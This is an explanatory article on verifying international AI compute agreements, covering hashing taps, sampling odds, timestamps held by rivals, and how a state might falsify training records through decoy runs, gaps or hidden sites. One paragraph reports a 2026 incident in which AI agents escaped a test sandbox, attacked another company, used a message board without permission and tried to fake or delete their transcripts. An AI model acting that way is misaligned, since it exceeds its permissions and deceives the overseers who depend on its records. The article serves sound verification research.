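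5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The laboratory loads the matching data into a secure facility, which hashes it again and repeats the calculations. The verifier learns whether they match without seeing the data.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts with the remaining 40. If the verifier picks the first hash, the laboratory has to supply both answers.

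The splitter has no software that either side could attack, and neither side has to trust the other's processors. The laboratory can use its copy of the hashes to confirm that the verifier receives nothing else, but it cannot interfere with the verifier's branch of the fibre.

This design could expose omissions that daily logs cannot, because the laboratory decides what to include in its logs, whereas the device hashes everything that crosses the boundary. If somebody switches the device off, the verifier notices that the hashes have stopped. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds a list in which the laboratory states which file each run of hashes covers. The list is only a claim, but the verifier can test any entry by demanding the data.

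Training mostly happens inside the building, however, where the device cannot monitor it. The device would hash training data entering the building and a finished model leaving it, but not the versions saved every evening. Cankaya and colleagues designed the device mainly for the answers that a model sends to customers, and they plan to describe taps on the internal connections in later work. Until such taps exist, the verifier would still need the laboratory to commit to its saved models and training data separately.

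The storage needed is large but affordable. For a data centre with 100,000 AI chips working at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the laboratory would store 1,260 petabytes of data a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and the verifier 200 petabytes of hashes. The laboratory's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that every token has its own packet and every packet its own hash. Hashing 100 packets together would cut the verifier's storage to two petabytes a year.

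Larger groups also protect the laboratory's secrets. A hash hides a record only if nobody can guess its contents. A model chooses each token from about 200,000 options, so a verifier who can predict the rest of a packet can hash every option and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a passage of ordinary text shorter than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in a packet or hashing many packets together. A short training log with predictable entries would have the same weakness, which the laboratory could remove by adding a random number before hashing, as OpenTimestamps does.

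The design depends on the laboratory having no other way to send data out of the building. With a hidden cable or radio link, it could send out results that the device never hashed. Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical monitoring to others. The system overview proposes using guards, cameras and sensors to check who enters, how the cables run, and whether the equipment gives off suspicious radio signals or sounds. Even on the monitored links, the laboratory could hide some information in ordinary traffic. The design reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

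Cankaya and colleagues say their design still needs a hardware test. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Faster commercial parts exist. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of network taps to timestamp trading data. The team expects a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months. This would show whether the parts work together, but testing whether the device could withstand an attack by a state would require specialist attackers.

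### How much a random sample catches

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200. The chance that all the checked records are true is 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or about 4%, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching the laboratory. Under the deterrence rule described at the start, falsifying records on this scale would be worthwhile only if the gain exceeded 96% of the harm from exposure.

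The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of records, so the verifier can test a billion with the same effort as a million. But 0.1% of a billion is a million false records. Rarer falsehoods are much harder to find. If one record in a million is false, 3,200 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding one, and a 96% chance would take about 3.2 million checks. If one of the laboratory's 1,096 daily logs is false, testing 100 of them will miss it about nine times in ten.

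The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. Checks of training logs may not, because they rely on the imperfect transcript tests described in the previous section.

### A rival as witness

A rival government is a good witness because it doesn't take orders from the laboratory's government and has no motive to help a competitor backdate records. If the laboratory presents a log in 2030 and says it dates from March 2027, the rival's inspectors can look for its hash in their own files from that month, without trusting anyone else's clock or signature.

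If the rival confirms that a hash arrived on 3 March 2027, an arbitrator has good reason to believe it, because the admission helps the rival's opponent. The arbitrator learns little if the rival says that no hash arrived, because a dishonest verifier would say the same.

A rival can also prevent parallel histories by accepting only one root for each day. The laboratory could still write two versions of its log, but it would have to choose between them that evening.

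In an agreement with several members, two rival governments might want to hide a joint violation from the rest, and each could then confirm the other's false dates. Sending the hashes to every member would be safer.

### When the verifier lies

Suppose in 2030 the inspectors accuse the laboratory of training on stolen documents, and its log for 3 March 2027 would help clear it. The rival could delete the hash and claim it never arrived. The rival could also have tampered with the hashing device in 2027 to produce wrong hashes, so that genuine data would later look false.

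The laboratory's own copy of the hashes protects it from the tampered device. The laboratory can hash the stored data the same day, notice any mismatch with the hash in the fibre, and complain while both sides can still inspect the equipment. The copy is less useful if the rival denies receiving a hash, because an arbitrator can't tell whether the laboratory received that copy in 2027 or made it up in 2030.

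A signed receipt would settle that dispute. Each evening the verifier would sign the laboratory's root and the date, then send the signed statement back. Existing designs include something similar. Shavit's chips wait for an acknowledgement from the verifier's server, and in one option that Baker and colleagues describe, chips lose some functions if confirmation doesn't arrive in time. Those messages are meant to prevent unrecorded work, but if the verifier signed and dated them, the laboratory could also keep them as evidence.

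Each receipt could include a hash of the one before, as in a linked timestamp, so the rival could not disown one receipt without disowning every later one.

The verifier might still refuse to sign, or later claim that somebody had stolen its key. The laboratory can guard against both by publishing the same root in a newspaper or on a blockchain that evening. This establishes the date even if the verifier disputes it, but doesn't prove that the laboratory sent the verifier anything. The agreement could solve this by treating publication as delivery.

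The rival also has its own records to protect. If both governments are under inspection, each holds the other's hashes and needs the other's receipts, so a government that starts denying it received hashes can expect the other to do the same.

### Logs that a company keeps and anchors itself

A company can also commit to its records without involving a foreign government. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes this for AI agents, programs that use tools and exchange messages to carry out tasks. The proposal responds to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around the isolation of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had no permission to use. Investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts.

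In Brömme's design, the company records important events, such as a message between agents, a command to another program or a person's approval. It writes each event in a standard format, hashes it and anchors the hash in a blockchain, either alone or in a Merkle tree with others. Without a standard format, two programs might write the same event with different spacing, which would change the hash. The company also numbers the events and links each to the previous one, because the order in which hashes reach the blockchain may depend on fees and network delays.

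The anchored hashes would expose an agent that later edited a transcript, but anyone who controls the recording system can suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. Brömme acknowledges this and points out that a log inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. The paper doesn't test the design's performance or security.

That trust may be reasonable when a company is investigating its own agents and wants an accurate record, but not when the company is a state-backed laboratory that is itself under suspicion. The table compares the designs for the latter case, assuming the outside parties are honest and nobody bypasses the device.

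| Act | Daily hashes sent to a rival | Device on the outside links | Company's own anchored log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdate or alter a record | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Leave out a record | Exposed only if it leaves a gap | Exposed if the data crossed the boundary | Exposed only if it leaves a gap |
| Record a falsehood at the time | Needs separate tests | May fail when the facility repeats the calculation | Needs separate tests |
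| Prepare parallel histories | Prevented if the rival accepts one root a day | Prevented for data that crossed the boundary | Possible unless rules fix where each record goes |

A company's own anchors can give dates as reliable as a rival's, but they protect less against omissions and parallel histories. However, a laboratory can start using them before any agreement exists. Shavit suggested in 2023 that companies voluntarily publish hashes of their training transcripts, but noted that this would not prove they had trained no other models. If two governments reached an agreement only in 2029, a laboratory that had anchored its logs since 2027 could still prove when it wrote them.

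## Whether a state can backdate its own AI records

A state can backdate its own AI records if it controls everyone who could contradict the date. Once people abroad hold a hash of a day's log, the state can no longer change that log undetected. It can still write false logs on the day itself, commit to several versions, leave work out, or arrange a gap in which no hashes are sent abroad. The table lists these strategies for the laboratory and its government in a scenario where foreign inspectors ask for the logs in 2030.

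| Strategy | What the state must control | When it must act | What would expose it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdate with domestic dates only | The authorities, logs and witnesses that date the record | Any time before the inspection | A copy abroad, an informant or a careless mistake | Any record with any date |
| Insert a record after a hash went abroad | A way to break the hash function, or a full quorum of witness keys if the checker has no saved hash | Any time before the inspection | The saved hash | Withholding a record, but not replacing it |
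| Prepare parallel histories | The laboratory | The same day | A rule of one numbered entry a day | A choice of versions, if there is no such rule |
| Leave work out | The laboratory, or an undeclared site | The same day | A missing number or a power meter at a declared site; satellites, chip tracking or informants at an undeclared one | Secret training at a site nobody finds |
| Record a decoy run | The laboratory, and spare or hidden chips | Throughout the training | A count of chip-hours, or an informant | False logs that pass every check of their dates |
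| Create a gap | The cables and the border | During the gap | The gap itself | Rewriting the days inside the gap |

### When every witness is domestic

Suppose in 2027 the laboratory lodged its hashes only with a domestic timestamping authority and a public log with 16 domestic witnesses. In 2030 its government wants to substitute a different laboratory log for 3 March 2027. The authority signs a token with that date for the new log's hash. The public log's operator builds a new tree that contains the hash from that day onwards, and each witness cosigns the tree's daily checkpoints with the old dates. That takes about 17,500 signatures, which a computer can produce in under a minute. Every cryptographic check then succeeds, because the state holds all the keys the checks depend on.

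More domestic witnesses wouldn't help the inspectors, and neither would a foreign witness with a hidden domestic owner. The state's remaining risks are mistakes and leaks. The forged log has to be consistent with surrounding logs, electricity bills and staff emails, and anyone who helped forge it could talk. But a state with three years to prepare could be more careful than WoSign was.

### When a hash has gone abroad

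Suppose the laboratory also sent each day's hash to the inspectors, who kept it. A false log for 3 March 2027, written in 2030, would have to match the hash the inspectors received that day, and nobody knows a practical way to produce such a file if the hash function is SHA-256.

Attacking the archive would be easier for the state. The threat model assumes the state has some of the world's best hackers, who might replace the hash in the inspectors' computers. But three years of daily hashes take up only about 35 kilobytes. Printed one to a line, they fill 22 sheets of paper, so the inspectors can lock one copy in a safe and give others to several governments.

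An arbitrator who saved no checkpoint in 2027 is easier to deceive with stolen witness keys, so they would need to compare the checkpoint they are given with the inspectors' copy or a blockchain anchor.

The state can also refuse to produce the log and claim that a fire destroyed it. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that inspectors may presume it conceals a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Under such a rule, losing a log would count against the laboratory even if nobody learned what was in it.

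The protection starts only on the day the first hash goes abroad. Hashing older logs that day would guard against later changes but would not show when the laboratory wrote them.

### A thousand logs under one root

A hash held abroad stops the laboratory from changing its account later, unless it committed to several versions at once. A laboratory that expects ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a safety test failed, can put 1,024 versions of a day's log, one for each combination of answers, under a single root hash.

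If each log is one megabyte, a day's versions take up about one gigabyte. An ordinary computer can hash that in seconds, and the tree adds only 1,023 short calculations. Three years of these versions would fit on a single hard drive. Ten more questions would raise the number of versions to about a million, or about a terabyte a day.

Preparing conflicting versions of a record is easy only for facts that leave no other trace. If one version lists news articles as the model's training data and another lists military documents, the laboratory also needs saved models that match each version. It would have to do some separate training for each version that has to pass the transcript tests.

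An agreement can prevent the scheme by allowing one numbered entry per day for each facility. If the laboratory's logs start on 1 March 2027, the log for 3 March is entry 3. The inspectors accept only one entry 3 from that facility, and the laboratory must be able to open every entry it has sent.

The agreement must also specify what an entry contains, because a single entry could be the root of a hash tree containing 1,024 logs. The simplest rule is that each entry is the hash of one complete file. If the laboratory wants to reveal one hour without revealing the whole day, the agreement could prescribe a tree with 32 places, 24 of them holding the hourly sections. Every proof would then contain exactly five hashes. If the laboratory hid 1,024 versions under one of the places, the proof would need 15 hashes, and the inspectors would reject it. The format would also have to mark files differently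 from pairs of hashes, so that nobody could pass off one as the other.

The laboratory could still send one version of entry 3 to its rival and another to a neutral country. The recipients would notice if they compared copies. The chain of Bitcoin payments described earlier would prevent this without such a comparison. Tomescu and Devadas built a working version, described in *Catena*, that puts one statement in each payment.

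A checker needs only the block headers and about 600 bytes of proof per statement, not the whole blockchain. The system allows one statement every ten minutes, and checkers should wait an hour before relying on it. Tomescu and Devadas put the fee at 7 to 12 US cents per statement when they wrote, so three years of daily entries would cost one facility between $77 and $132. The agreement would have to name the first payment in each facility's chain. Otherwise, a state could start two chains and decide later which was official.

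A slide from a 2018 lecture by Tomescu and Devadas describes a statement protected in this way: "Might be false, but everybody sees it."

### Missing days and missing buildings

Numbered entries also expose missing days. If entry 4 arrives without entry 3, the inspectors know that evening that something is wrong. A laboratory has to send an entry even when it did no work that day, or it could later explain any missing day as a holiday.

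The laboratory can still send an entry that leaves out some of the day's work. To notice this, inspectors need a physical measurement to compare with the log. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method that recognises AI training from the pattern of a whole facility's electricity use. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected it in almost every five-minute window. A log that reported an idle day would then conflict with the meter readings. A cheating laboratory would try to disguise the pattern, so inspectors couldn't rely on the meter alone.

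Inspectors don't expect entries from a building they don't know about, so they have to find it by looking for the building itself or the chips inside it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site must be for current methods to miss it, measuring size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Size of site | What an observer can see |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size |
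| 1,000 H100s | Uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. The owners of these facilities weren't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state hiding its sites could have a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they thought the upper end would be difficult.

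A secret facility also needs chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Their estimate is rough, but it limits how large a hidden cluster could be.

Even the smaller sites could carry out training runs that some proposed AI agreements would ban. Four of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above a fixed number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets the lowest limit, at 10<sup>24</sup>, and two others set the highest, at 10<sup>27</sup>. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate,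 a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in eight years. With 100,000 H100s, it would reach the highest in under ten months.

The state could also divide the work. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips might train a large model together, so they would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret buildings. Tracking works best for chips not yet made, because a state may already have hidden some existing ones.

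Concealing a single large site would be expensive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but that this would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost. The main obstacle is that large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. Data centers in mines or excavated caverns would be much easier to maintain.

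Good records from declared sites can help a little with this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests checking that every publicly available model comes from a recorded training run. A state then couldn't release a model trained at a hidden site without exposing the site. It could still use the model in secret, and the paper acknowledges that governments might continue an AI race this way.

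### What a decoy run would cost

At a declared site, the laboratory has to log something every day. Suppose it wants to hide a forbidden training run that uses 10,000 chips for 100 days (a million chip-days).

Making up the records would take almost no effort. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested this on small neural networks. Their forger trained a network honestly for part of the run, then filled in the rest by copying earlier statistics and adding a little noise. Given one forged run and one honest run, three statistical detectors rated the forged one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

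Rerunning the computation worked much better. When half of a run was invented, rerunning ten randomly chosen segments exposed the forgery every time. When a tenth was invented, between 31% and 49% of the forgeries went undetected, depending on the type of network. By the usual sampling formula, inspectors would need to rerun 29 segments to catch such a forgery 95% of the time. If they announce their choices during the run rather than after it, the laboratory will know when the checks are over and can invent the rest.

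Rerunning segments doesn't expose a decoy run, in which the laboratory really trains a harmless model and logs that training instead of the forbidden run. The cost depends on how large the harmless model has to be. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, which gives these estimates:

| What the inspectors can establish | Cheapest decoy | Cost compared with the forbidden run |
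|---|---|---|
| The logs describe a real training run | A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the data | 1% |
| The logs lead to the model that the laboratory offers to the public, and the forbidden data came in only during the last tenth of training | A harmless copy of the last tenth | 10% |
| The logs lead to the public model, and the forbidden data came in from the start | A second full-sized run | About 100% |
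| All the chip-hours at the declared site went into logged work | The site's ordinary, permitted work | Nothing extra, but the forbidden run needs a hidden site |

The 1% decoy is the least realistic for a leading laboratory, because a small model wouldn't explain what 10,000 chips had been doing for 100 days. The decoy would work only if nobody compared the logs with the laboratory's products or its chips. Nguyen and colleagues describe this kind of gap in their own method, where a dishonest researcher could submit logged segments from one run and the finished model from another. Inspectors would close the gap by checking that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the final segment ends at the submitted model.

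If a laboratory trains both a public model and a secret one, the cost depends mostly on when the two runs separate. The models can share nine-tenths of their training if the stolen documents are needed only at the end, but the laboratory needs two complete runs if the documents have to go in from the beginning.

Scher and Thiergart describe an approach in which a data centre logs all its work, lets inspectors verify the log, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The laboratory could not then fit a forbidden run into the declared site and would need a hidden one. At $30,000 a chip, a price that Baker and colleagues use, 10,000 chips for a hidden site would cost $300 million before the building and its power supply, which is a large sum for a company but not for a major state.

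The count has to be accurate. If inspectors can't account for 5% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the laboratory has the equivalent of 5,000 chips to use as it likes. It could finish the million chip-days in 200 days without a hidden site.

The state would have less freedom if the hardware produced the hashes as it ran, as in the designs described earlier. But Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, doubts that the security features in today's chips would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, because their designers built them for commercial customers.

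### Cut cables and expelled inspectors

All these protections assume that the hashes keep arriving. Suppose somebody cuts the cables between the two countries during a crisis. A repair ship restores the link four weeks later, and the laboratory delivers 28 daily hashes at once. The hashes prove that the 28 logs existed on the day of delivery, but not that they existed any earlier.

Normally the laboratory has to decide by evening what to log for that day, but during the gap it has up to four weeks. It can run a forbidden experiment, see whether the result is useful, and then decide whether to log the experiment or a decoy. It can also try a false log against every published test and revise it until it passes. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform almost 10<sup>25</sup> operations in four weeks, about ten times the strictest proposed limit for a training run.

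The logs on either side of the gap still restrict what the state can write in it. The laboratory committed to a saved model on the last evening before the cables failed, so the first log in the gap has to continue from that model, and the state can't alter anything older.

The two governments could shorten such gaps by agreeing on other channels in advance. A state can combine the entries from all its facilities into a single hash, which is only 64 characters long. Somebody can read it over a satellite telephone in a few minutes, a radio station can broadcast it, or a diplomat can carry it to a neutral country's embassy. The state can also include it in a Bitcoin payment sent through any connection that still works.

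The agreement could set a deadline for each channel, such as one day for the telephone, two for the radio and three for the embassy. A gap of four weeks would then shrink to three days, in which 10,000 H100s can perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Neutral countries can also record the radio broadcast, so the other side can't claim that it never received the hash.

With such channels in place, a long silence is hard to excuse, because a site that can draw 10 megawatts for its chips has enough power to run a radio. But in a war, the enemy might jam the broadcasts or bomb the data centre, and an honest laboratory could lose its logs along with its equipment. Inspectors would then have to treat the missing weeks as unknown rather than as proof of cheating.

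If a state expels the inspectors, hashes can continue to arrive, but nobody can check the logs they cover. When the inspectors return, they can make up for some of this by demanding a random sample of logs from the months they missed. They will find it harder to establish whether anyone moved chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, chip owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring, so AI chips must either be monitored constantly on site or stay switched off until the technology improves. During hostilities, a government that has expelled the inspectors is unlikely to let anyone confirm that the chips are off.

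Sanctions are a weaker excuse for a gap, because a direct exchange between the two governments needs no commercial timestamping service.

Inspectors can use statistics to check claims of equipment failure. Suppose both sides agree from tests that an honestly operated sending device fails on one day in 200. Over 1,096 days, inspectors should expect five or six failures. If the laboratory reports 20, the chance of that many or more from ordinary faults is less than one in half a million. Two independent devices would both fail on the same day once in 40,000 days, or about once a century. A power cut or a severed cable could still disable both, so they should have separate power supplies and cable routes.

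A laboratory that wants only one extra day can stay within the expected number of failures. Inspectors could examine the days around every failure more closely, since a cheating laboratory would use a failure as an excuse when it most needed one.

### The dispute over deterrence

People who work on verification disagree about how much these measures achieve. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that they can deter cheating, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to succeed every time, unlike an attacker who doesn't mind discovery and can keep trying. Even weak checks add up over time, so if inspectors have a 2% chance of exposing a deception in any month, they have a 52% chance of exposing it within three years.

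Outside dating prevents a state from revising a false record to fit evidence that emerges later. Suppose a defector arrives in 2035 with an email showing that a state laboratory used stolen military documents in March 2027. If the laboratory had never deposited a hash of its logs abroad, it could produce a new version that explained the email away. With the hash on deposit, it has to defend the version it wrote at the time, even against tests that researchers have invented since.

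Critics reply that a state can still timestamp false records, such as those of a decoy run, and that perfect timestamps may even make the decoy more convincing. Commenters on the draft raised two more objections, one of which was that the scheme fails if a government and its companies can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. The draft's author agreed that this was a very important problem but treated it as outside the design.

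The other objection was about false alarms, since deterrence works only if an alarm usually means cheating. A commenter argued that a state could keep its violations within the normal error rate until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms. Suppose inspectors make 10,000 checks a year and one honest record in 1,000 fails, which produces about ten false alarms a year. If cheating adds two more, the total is 12, but honest states would produce 12 or more in about three years out of ten. If only one honest record in a million failed, two alarms in the same year would be very strong evidence of cheating.

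The critics' point about false alarms is weak against dating the logs but much stronger against tests of the logs' contents. An honest file fails to match its hash only after a fault such as a damaged disk or a flipped bit, and spare copies can usually resolve the mismatch. Deciding whether a training run broke the rules takes more judgement, and the draft would give much of that work to AI systems, which make mistakes.

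Measurements could settle part of the dispute. An important one is the error rate when inspectors repeat training on large models. The draft's author reported that repeated runs of a finished model give identical results if the inspectors know the exact conditions. The commenter accepted this for finished models but not for training. The evidence from Nguyen and colleagues is mixed. On one type of network, small differences between runs on the same hardware forced them to set a tolerance so loose that a segment that was 30% invented passed. Their largest network had about 500,000 parameters, so the error rate for a leading model is still unknown.

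The number of chips outside the system matters even more. A state with a million unaccounted-for chips can keep excellent records at its declared sites and train elsewhere. If investigators can account for all but a few thousand, it has to cheat at the declared sites, where it faces power meters, chip counts and reruns. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

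The value of the logs as evidence also depends on what the laboratory could foresee. If a treaty bans a practice in 2027, the laboratory knows from the first day what to leave out of its logs, and the critics are largely right. But suppose scientists discover in 2030 that a training method everyone had considered harmless makes models dangerous. The 2027 logs are then "tamper-unpredictable" on that question, in Haber and Stornetta's term, so the logs whose hashes are held abroad are good evidence of whether the laboratory used the method.

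Deterrence depends on what other governments would do if they caught a state cheating. If the state expects to gain more from a secret model than it would lose from exposure, even certain detection won't stop it. Browser makers could punish WoSign by refusing its certificates, but nobody has such a simple way to punish a major state.
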